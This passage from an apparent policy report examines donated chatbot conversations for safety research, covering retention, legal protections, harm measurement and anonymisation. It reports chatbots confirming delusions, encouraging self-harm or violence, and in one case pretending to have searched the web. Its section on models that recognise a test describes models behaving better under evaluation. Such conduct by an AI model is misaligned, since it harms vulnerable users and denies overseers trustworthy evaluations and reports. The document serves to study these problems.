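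Researchers' own plans can also change. A team might collect chats to study loneliness and later want to use them to train a model that detects suicidal users. Many donors would approve, but they would not have agreed to this use when they donated their chats.

### Keeping records for safety

Deleting every conversation makes it harder to detect misuse that is visible only across several of them. Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to this problem for business customers in 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

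Anthropic requires businesses that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but called it essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI agrees that it needs to see a pattern over time. One of its staff gave the example of a person who asks two questions that could each be innocent, one about a weakness in a company's software and another, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

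OpenAI's proposed answer, Private Safety Processing, would look for such patterns without giving the company access to the text. The customer would either keep the data on its own systems or hold the keys to encrypted data stored by OpenAI. OpenAI would receive only a narrow warning signal. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, and the system did not cover ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

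If the system works, companies will have less reason to say that they must keep readable records for safety. The system would be less useful to an outside researcher, because it warns only of dangers that somebody has already told it to look for. Anthropic's approach keeps the text, but only for a month, which limits how much a thief or a court could obtain at any one time. A court can lift that limit, as happened when a judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it had also promised to delete within 30 days.

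### The companies already hold the conversations

The simplest reply to the critics is that the conversations exist whether or not anyone builds an independent store. OpenAI would still have Helen's nine chats, and a court could still demand them. Without the store, she would face most of the same risk, and nobody outside OpenAI would learn whether the chatbot had treated her well.

A central store would add privacy risk by creating a second copy of people's conversations, although blocking it wouldn't protect their privacy by itself. If two holders each had a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, and the risks were independent, someone with records in both would face an almost 2% chance of at least one leak. The extra risk would fall only on donors, who are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

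The reply also weakens over time. Suppose Helen donates her history in May and deletes her ChatGPT account in June. Once OpenAI erases its copy, the store holds the only one. A store could reduce this problem by setting its own deletion dates and reminding donors that deleting a chat in the app does not delete the donated copy.

### Legal shields for research data

American law can also protect research records from courts and police more strongly than it protects a company's records, for example through a Certificate of Confidentiality under section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, automatically issues certificates to studies it funds that collect identifiable, sensitive information. Other health researchers can apply for one, but the agency may refuse.

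A researcher with a certificate must not disclose participants' information in any federal, state or local proceeding unless the participant consents. Until Congress strengthened the law in 2016, certificates let researchers refuse a demand but did not require them to. Under the stronger law, a store's managers could not volunteer a sample to settle an argument, as Anthropic did. The protection has no end date and still applies when other researchers receive copies of the data. It covers names and any other information that carries even a very small risk of identifying someone, which probably includes Helen's de-identified chats.

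The certificate has several gaps:

- It covers the research copy only. Police who want Helen's chats can still go to OpenAI.
- It does not override laws that require reports to the authorities, for example about child abuse. People admit to many things in chatbot conversations, so a store would need to decide in advance what its staff must report.
- It protects the subjects of the research. Whether it would cover what Helen wrote about her sister Joan is less clear.
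- It does not bind foreign courts, and American courts have rarely tested it.

A study of distress or medical advice would fit the health agencies' purposes well. A general-purpose store that also served people studying programming or elections might have difficulty getting a certificate for everything it held.

Statistical agencies have a different legal protection, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. It applies when a federal agency collects data under a promise of confidentiality and for statistical purposes only. Nobody may use the data in identifiable form for law enforcement, regulation or any other non-statistical purpose without the respondent's informed consent. An employee who deliberately discloses such data can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Census Bureau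 has its own, older secrecy law, which the Supreme Court relied on in 1982 when it refused to let local governments obtain the bureau's address lists.

The 2002 act can cover outside researchers if an agency makes them its agents and supervises their work, but it would not cover an independent charity that collected chats on its own. It also permits only research that describes groups, so a psychologist could count the replies that encouraged secrecy but could not publish Helen's case in a recognisable form.

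Neither legal protection stops a hacker, and a criminal penalty for deliberate disclosure doesn't prevent accidental exposure through a badly configured database. Congress can also remove the protection, as it did in 1942 when it suspended census secrecy for the war effort. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the government the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. They had answered the census under a promise of secrecy. If a central store deleted records when researchers no longer needed them, fewer would be exposed if a future law removed their protection.

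## Whether safety research needs the text itself

Every extra copy of a conversation can leak or end up in court, so researchers should ask for the text only when counts and summaries cannot answer their question. Answering the four questions below about Helen Marsh's conversations takes very different amounts of text.

| Question | Least access that could answer it | What Helen's record supplies |
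|---|---|---|
| How often does the chatbot agree that a user should hide an illness from family? | Tallies | One case in a count |
| How did it come to agree? | The text of a conversation | The exchange about her sister Joan |
| Did it become more agreeable over twelve days? | A linked history | Nine conversations in order |
| Would the next model do the same? | Recent text, with the model's version | A conversation up to one of her messages, which the new model then answers |

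The last question does not require knowing which conversations came from the same person, so a store could answer it without keeping histories together.

### Counting a known problem

If researchers can define a problem in advance, a company can count how often it occurs without showing them any conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, using Anthropic's own system for producing aggregates. It looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, and Claude rated each relevant conversation on a scale from "none" to "severe". Claude rated the risk of distorted beliefs as severe in about 1,100 conversations (0.076%), for example because the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

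The study also examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Regulators could use this result, because a company that trained its models to earn thumbs-up ratings might make the problem worse.

Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They report that over 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a case that Claude rated "severe" and a human rated "moderate" would count as a match. Privacy rules also limited them to single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a user had sent a break-up message Claude wrote unless the user said so in the same chat.

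Tallies depend on an AI model's ability to recognise the problem, and some problems are harder to recognise than others. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations that users of the companion chatbot Replika had posted on Reddit as screenshots. The models' accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. Even good models struggled to recognise manipulation and flagged some harmless conversations. One person set the correct answers and revised them after seeing the models' answers, which probably raised the models' scores. But the test deliberately included many conversations on which models had disagreed, so its conversations were harder to classify than ordinary ones.

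### Reading how a conversation goes wrong

Users often don't complain when a chatbot fails them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, so a company that counted only complaints and corrections would have missed most of the failures.

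The two researchers did not yet know what to count, so they had to begin by reading conversations, including 100 that each reviewed by hand. From these they developed categories such as a confident wrong answer that the user accepts, or a plausible reply to a question the user didn't ask.

The 79% share of unnoticed failures should be read with care, because most of the conversations had only one user message, and someone who leaves after one reply has had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the labels when both worked from the same summary of warning signs, but on 86% when they read only the conversations.

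*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers obtained usable logs for 19 people, some through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the researchers listed 53 kinds of message, reduced the list to 28, and had a Gemini model label every message.

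The order of the messages mattered. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. This doesn't prove that romance kept people talking, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to flirt and to continue it.

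The researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages, but only 82 of 133 violent ones, so Gemini's count of violent messages was more than 60% too high. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. It encouraged violence in a third of the violent cases. (One passage gives 17% for this, apparently by confusion with the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

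Without the text, Moore and colleagues would have had to trust Gemini's flags and depend on what people remembered. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) relies on such memories, using 185 reports from users and people who knew them. These reports can reveal that a harm exists and roughly when it began, but someone recovering from a delusion may not remember exactly what the chatbot said.

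Research on dependence also needs full conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) draws on a survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to share conversations. The researchers excluded 37 who sent only screenshots of fragments. They analysed the remaining 155 transcripts with AI models on their own machines, so that no outside AI company received them.

### Following one person

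*When Chatbots Accommodate* shows how much donated material can shrink before analysis. The researchers had 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, and 145 remained after they removed role-play unconnected to the user's real life and conversations too short to analyse. From these they could estimate how each service tended to reply to a distressed user, but not how its replies changed over time.

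*When Chatbots Accommodate* used a separate experiment in which 110 people talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks. When users described inner distress, the chatbot's rate of follow-up questions fell by about eight percentage points a week, while it increasingly set limits or referred them elsewhere. Four weekly samples that weren't linked by user could have shown the fall, but not whether the same people were receiving fewer questions. Because the study scheduled the sessions, it is uncertain whether the same thing happens when people return by choice.

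Unlinked samples can also exaggerate how much people change as they learn to use a system. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Users as a group moved towards longer, more complex requests, but individuals changed only about a third as much. Most of the group trend came from new users who behaved differently from the start.

Hicke and Tomlinson published only averages covering more than 200 users. They needed the linked histories to calculate these averages, but readers can understand the result without seeing the histories.

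Surveys and interviews can follow people without any logs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It linked sustained chatbot companionship with lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. The survey measured well-being, which logs alone could not have done, but it could not identify which chatbot messages might have contributed to lower well-being.

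*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support, through interviews, diaries and group discussions over six months. Many had started with work or study and drifted into personal matters without noticing. One said, "I actually don't remember how I got started". Their chat histories could show when that change happened. The interviews showed why people carried on, which was often that they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. Researchers studying psychological harm that develops slowly should ideally have both chat histories and interviews.

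### Trying a new model on real conversations

OpenAI has used real conversations to test models before release, which it could not have done with summaries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. Across several releases, they used about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

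When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1, where the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched for something. However, for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases of this fault per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one.

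For GPT-5.4, the replay method was no more accurate overall than taking a simple tally of problems from the previous model and assuming that each would stay as common. The replay method was more accurate where rates had changed substantially, but nobody knows in advance which rates those will be.

Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations for each model, their predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These results are probably the best available measure of what outside researchers lose by relying on old public text, though they cover only OpenAI's models. An independent store of recent conversations could reduce that loss.

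### Simulated users

Researchers could avoid handling private conversations if AI models could simulate users convincingly, though some models do this better than others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares real and simulated replies in WildChat conversations where the chatbot had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its replies depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right, which made much less difference to real users.

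Three other simulators, including two based on Claude, came close to the real users. So simulation may work for some purposes, but Huang needed real conversations to learn which simulators to trust.

Simulated users also tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short when it played a customer, compared with 15.3% of real customers' messages. Simulated customers also supplied names and order numbers that real ones left out, creating what the paper calls an "easy mode" for the system under test. In *ToolTurns* (2026), however, an AI judge scored simulated and human users almost equally on clarity and awareness of context, although the simulated ones were wordier and more cooperative.

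This research mostly concerns practical tasks and short disagreements. A simulator that convincingly imitates a customer returning shoes may still be a poor substitute for someone who has confided in a chatbot every night since a divorce. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests for delusion-related behaviour need long conversations that resemble those of vulnerable people, which general collections of chats don't provide.

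Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose another option, which is to recruit large panels of consenting volunteers who would use commercial AI systems in a controlled setting and describe what they did. Panels would capture more human variety than a script does. For dangerous subjects, though, the plan relies on safer substitute tasks, so researchers would not observe anyone in a real crisis.

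### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A good score on an obvious test is therefore less reassuring, although the ability to spot a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour.

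Models may still suspect a test after being told that they are dealing with real users. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested.

Developers can make safety tests more realistic, but they need records of real use to compare them with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to defeat its safeguards. This is encouraging, though a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) lets outsiders measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, using 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Outsiders can replace the records as they age.

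Sometimes a summary of real use is enough to build a better test. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute summarised tasks from its own staff's Claude Code sessions and ran them in its testing system, which let it separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. The institute could use its own records, but a university group studying companion chatbots would have to get records from someone else.

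### The arithmetic of rare harms

Some of the worst harms are so rare that a small store will probably contain no examples. If a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a store of *N* conversations should contain *Np* cases on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly *e*^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. The table uses a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

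| Conversations in the store | Expected cases | Chance of no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 24,521 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 138,231 (the size of InVivoGPT) | 1.4 | 25% |
| 250,000 (about one sample in Anthropic's pilot) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1.5 million (the sample in *Who's in Charge?*) | 15 | Almost zero |

A researcher who found no cases in the smallest store could conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm occurred in fewer than about one in 8,200 conversations. A 95% chance of finding at least one case would require about 300,000 conversations. Collecting 100 cases, enough to allow some comparison between them, would require about ten million.

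The calculation assumes that conversations are independent, but harmful ones often come from the same few people, so the number of donors can matter more than the number of conversations. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* were typical, there would be an 81% chance that none of them showed such signs in a particular week, however many conversations they had given. Over several years, the chance that at least one donor showed them would be higher.

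A larger sample also brings more false alarms. Suppose a very good classifier catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a sample of 250,000, it would flag about 250 harmless conversations along with the two or three harmful ones. A count of its flags would be about 100 times too high, and the only way to correct it is for someone to read the flagged conversations. If the results were reported only as groups of similar conversations, the two or three harmful conversations would probably fall below the minimum group size and be left out.

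Researchers can seek out rare cases rather than rely on a random sample. Moore and colleagues did this by recruiting people who had been harmed, but their 19 logs cannot show how common such harm is. A company can find that rate by searching all its traffic. For a psychologist, though, a modest collection of serious cases may be more useful than a much larger collection of ordinary chats.

### When aggregates are enough

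Companies that share only aggregates can argue that most policy decisions don't depend on what one chatbot said to one person, and they are often right. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI calls its estimates rough. But even if this one were three times the true figure, 400,000 people a week would still show these signs, and a government deciding whether chatbots need a crisis procedure would reach the same answer.

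Aggregates can also show which subjects deserve attention first. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. A company can also report how conversations develop, if somebody asks it to. In the same study, distorted beliefs usually grew during a chat, while users who asked for moral verdicts tended to follow a steadier pattern.

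When an aggregate statistic misleads, publishing a better one may be enough. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's finding that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues with a study of donated histories in which emotional use grew over time. Both findings can be true, and OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the share for each month, broken down by how long people had used ChatGPT.

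The argument for aggregates is weaker when a decision depends on the quality of the replies. A regulator that wants to know whether a crisis procedure works needs someone to read a sample, because automated labels can produce counts that are too high or too low. Gemini labelled too many messages as violent in the logs of delusional users. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, another Gemini model identified only about a third of the replies that human readers classed as pushback, limits or referrals. A regulator that relied on that model's count would have greatly underestimated how often the chatbots did these things.

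People who read the same conversation can still disagree about it. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether users had completed their tasks, the two agreed on only 62% of the conversations. But a researcher who has the text can discover such a disagreement and rewrite the question, while someone who has only a percentage may never learn about it.

Finding new kinds of harm requires more access than checking labels does, because nobody can specify in advance which conversations to sample. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful episodes with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They also ask for borderline cases, because researchers could not tell from harmful episodes alone which warning signs usually don't lead to harm.

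## Whether conversations can be made anonymous

Researchers who ask for anonymised records of harmful chats assume that someone can remove the details that identify a person and keep the rest of the conversation. Software can find most names, phone numbers and email addresses, but it has more trouble with ordinary facts, which may together identify one person.

### How software removes identifying details

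There are three main methods, and many tools combine them.

Pattern matching looks for text with a regular shape, such as an email address or a card number. It is quick and takes little computing power, but it can miss a phone number written partly in words. It can't find most names, because they have no regular shape.

Name recognition uses a model trained to label words as people, places or organisations. In Helen Marsh's conversations it should find "Joan" and "Tarrow". It would probably leave in the fact that she is the only local vet who treats horses, because that contains no name. Presidio, the Microsoft tool used for WildChat and ShareChat, combines name recognition with pattern matching.

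A language model can also rewrite the text, with instructions to remove anything that might identify the writer. It may detect that the horses are a clue, but it can miss clues that its instructions don't mention. It may also change details that a researcher needs. If it turned Helen's tremor into a headache, nobody could judge whether the chatbot had given her safe advice.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 tools for removing personal details from text, using artificial conversations with doctors, colleagues and chatbots. They took real combinations of traits from a US census survey, added invented details such as names and phone numbers, and had a model write the conversations. After each tool had cleaned the text, they used a model to try to recover the details. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered either a direct identifier, such as a name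 or phone number, or enough traits to leave fewer than five likely matches in the US population.

| Method | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure, another Microsoft tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt written by Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

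Azure did well partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. Few of the tools did much about implied details. The team chose people with distinctive combinations of traits, so the percentages are useful for comparing tools but are probably higher than they would be for ordinary chats.

Presidio also worked less well in Spanish and Chinese than in English, which is a problem for a multilingual collection like WildChat. On a smaller set of texts with details in standard form, the identification rate after Presidio was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages.

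Krčo and colleagues also tried a method in which one model guesses the writer's traits and another rewrites the text to defeat the guesses. The identification rate for details in standard form fell to 2% when they listed exactly which traits to hide, but was 44% when they listed only some of them. A repository could usually list only some of the traits, because people tell chatbots things that nobody thought to list.

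### Why a few ordinary facts are enough

Suppose a conversation reveals someone's town, job and illness. One person in 1,000 lives in the town, one in 2,000 has the job and one in 500 has the illness. If the traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three in a population of 300 million is:

300,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/500 = 0.3

Someone who does have all three is therefore probably the only one. The chance that nobody else matches is about 74% (*e*^−0.3).

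Deleting the town raises the expected number of matches to 300, which is much safer. But a long history contains many more facts. Each additional independent fact that one person in ten shares would cut the number of matches by a factor of ten, so two such facts would reduce it from 300 to 3.

Real traits are rarely independent. If the town is near a racecourse, horse vets will be more common there than the multiplication suggests. Other combinations are rarer. Krčo and colleagues give the example of a female chief executive aged 30, who is easier to identify than a male one aged 50. They also cite an estimate from 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans.

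A unique set of facts identifies someone only if another source connects some of those facts to a name. Helen's tremor appears on no public list, but her practice's website probably mentions that she treats horses in Tarrow. A stranger could find her through the public facts and then learn the private ones from the conversation.

### What a model can guess from the rest

Even when users don't state a trait, a model can often guess it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyses complete ChatGPT histories collected from paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model labelled 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. This may be too high, because the model was instructed to assume that whatever users asked about applied to them. Among the messages labelled as personal, work, education and daily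 habits were the most common subjects, and only 1.5% were about the user's age.

The researchers then used a model to remove messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model predicted three traits of 1,057 people from their remaining messages. Zaman and Garimella scored the predictions with F1, which combines how often a prediction was right with how many of the people in each group the model found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer. The first 5% of the history was enough for at least half of the people whose country or gender it predicted correctly.

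The age result is less impressive than it looks, since a much simpler program scored 0.48. The country result probably overstates how well a model could guess someone's country after ordinary de-identification. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed the names of people and places, but their method section describes using name recognition only to audit the messages. The instructions for removing messages don't mention places, so a question about buses in Lagos could have stayed in. Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese also gave the model an easy clue.

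The model made more errors with some groups than with others. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It correctly identified only 53% of the Pakistanis and 75% of the Nigerians, often taking the others for Americans or Britons. Its explanations show that it made these errors because it tended to treat technical skill as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth.

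Millions of people share the same country, gender and age, so these guesses alone did not identify anyone in this study. But they can narrow a search that starts from something more specific. Wrong guesses can also do harm, for example if an advertiser or an official treats a Pakistani programmer as an American one.

### Candidates and confirmed identities

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI system asked professionals how they used AI. The interviews are detailed free text, though the participants were answering an interviewer rather than using AI for their own purposes. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, and three teams have tried to work out who the participants were.

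Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, in which the interviewer had asked about a recent project. In 24 of them, the answer seemed to describe published work. Li used AI models with web search to look for the publications and found convincing matches for six. A match with a thesis identifies the interviewee, because a thesis has one author, but a match with a multi-author paper only narrows the candidates to its authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

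In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged nine identifications correct. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews.

| Study | Interviews tried | Confident candidates at first | Left after checking | Confirmed against a known identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
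| Li | 24 | 7 | 6 | None |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 11 | 9 | None |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 124 | 43 | None |

Of the 124 candidates in the largest study, 61 named a person, 60 pointed to Anthropic's own dataset, and three named a business. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each of the 61, and also searched again for the 60. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. The 43 matches that passed are 3.4% of the interviews.

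Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake four times. None of the teams had a list of the participants' real names. The true number of identifiable people could also be above 43, because a better search might find people this one missed.

When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That fairly describes what the redactions achieved, but readers of a redacted dataset could easily assume the redactions were meant to protect people.

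### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li chose 822 people whose names they already knew, because each had identified themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to a web page about themselves. A model wrote an artificial interview for each person, based on facts from the page but without their name. The five best systems named 47% to 48% of the people. Most of the 822 had a public profile, such as journalists, film-makers and professors, so the figure is a poor estimate for the average chatbot user. It is more relevant to someone like Helen, whose work probably has a website.

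Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of the interviews, choosing only those where at least one system had named the right person. Before any defence, the systems were right 75% of the time on average.

- Masking names with Presidio reduced this to 62%, and at least one system still succeeded on 85% of the interviews.
- Masking names and paraphrasing the text reduced it to 46%.
- Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%. Some systems noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors.

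Of these methods, substituting false facts gave the best protection, but it is a poor choice for safety research. If a repository changed Helen's profession, a researcher couldn't tell whether the chatbot had described the employment rules correctly.

Lermen and colleagues studied ordinary online writing. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI system with web search. The system correctly named 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

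Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. When 99% of its matches had to be correct, a system in their tests linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles from a fixed list, but it matched under 3% of users across Reddit's film forums. Opinions about films reveal much less about who someone is than years of comments about their work, and chatbot histories contain both kinds of text.

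### Linking one chat to another

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) gave software older, real chatbot conversations whose authors it could tell apart, and asked it whether newer ones came from any of the same people. The conversations came from WildChat and SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with AI coding tools.

The software correctly linked at least one new conversation for up to about 10% of the WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of roughly 30 programmers. At the same setting, it wrongly matched up to 10% of people who weren't in the older records. A match is therefore weak evidence for WildChat, because the software was about as likely to match a stranger wrongly as to link a known user correctly. It still did far better than random guessing, which linked no more than 1% of the WildChat users.

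The programmers were probably easier to link because they had more conversations, an average of 27 each compared with 7, and tended to return to the same projects. Half of the WildChat conversations contained 45 words or fewer from the user, which gives software little text to analyse. Rewriting the text did little to prevent linking, since one recognisable conversation was enough to link a person.

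WildChat's makers said that tracing a conversation to an individual was not feasible. Pham and colleagues did not name anyone, so they haven't disproved this. But if anonymization misses a user's name in one conversation, correctly linking that conversation to the user's others identifies the user in those too.

A repository could reduce the danger by splitting each history into separate chats with no code linking them. Researchers would then no longer be able to follow a person over time, and someone might still work out which chats came from the same person. In the same study, software grouped conversations by author much better than chance, though with many errors.

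### Europe's draft test

Data protection law stops applying once data are anonymous, so a repository has a strong incentive to claim that its data qualify. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out how to check such a claim in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted the draft on 7 July and invited comments until 30 October, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version may differ.

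The chance of identifying someone need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The draft has three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* describes one of the draft's examples, in which five patient records each have a different combination of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis. They fail.
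- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests, and that they could not have learned from general knowledge.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

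The definition of a record matters a great deal for a store. The EDPB counts all data known to relate to one person as a single record, even if it is spread over many rows. Helen's nine conversations are therefore one record, and a very different one from a single chat in which an unknown user asks how long to boil an egg, with no account code, time or location.

| Criterion | Helen's nine conversations without names or account details | The chat about the egg |
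|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails: hardly anyone else is a recently divorced horse vet with a tremor | Passes if other people ask the same thing |
| No Linkage | Fails: her practice's website describes the same vet | Passes, because nothing connects it to another record |
| No Inference | Fails: a reader learns about her health and what she is hiding from her sister | Passes: a reader learns only that someone was boiling an egg |

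Removing the name Tarrow would not make Helen's record anonymous if the remaining facts still identified her. Most donated histories are much longer than her nine conversations and would be even harder to anonymise.

Even a short chat can identify someone and reveal a health problem, as in the thirteen-word message "I'm the only horse vet in Tarrow and my hand has started shaking." A repository could keep harmless chats and delete ones like this, but that would cause the same loss to safety research as compar:IA's filter.

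The first criterion is also awkward to apply to free text. Few people type the same forty words, so on a literal reading almost every longer message is unique. *Anonymisation After SRB*, an online commentary by digidata, argues that a unique record need not be personal data, and that the test is whether someone could realistically use its uniqueness to distinguish the person and treat them differently. This view is sensible and matches the draft's requirement for further analysis.

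The draft gives holders two ways to apply the criteria. The simplified approach is cautious and fairly easy. The holder ignores differences in what possible readers know and can do, and treats the data as personal if anyone could in theory identify a person from it. Under the contextual approach, the holder works out who might realistically get the data, what else they know and what they could do with it.

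The egg passes under both approaches. Helen's history fails under the simplified approach, and whether it passes under the contextual approach depends on who could read it.

### Does control over access make the data anonymous?

People who favour a controlled research environment can defend it using the contextual approach. A file in a secure system has to resist re-identification only by the people who could realistically get it, rather than by every journalist, neighbour and AI system that might examine a published file.

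This argument has some legal support. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. Whether the data are personal for the institute depends on the institute's own ability to identify the patients, even if the hospital can still identify them.

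The argument works best for data with few details. In another example in the draft, a research institute holds a table with each patient's sex, year of birth, part of their postcode and diagnosis. Someone could connect a row to a patient only if they knew that the patient was in the table. The institute concludes that the people who might obtain the table wouldn't know who was in it and couldn't find out from the table itself.

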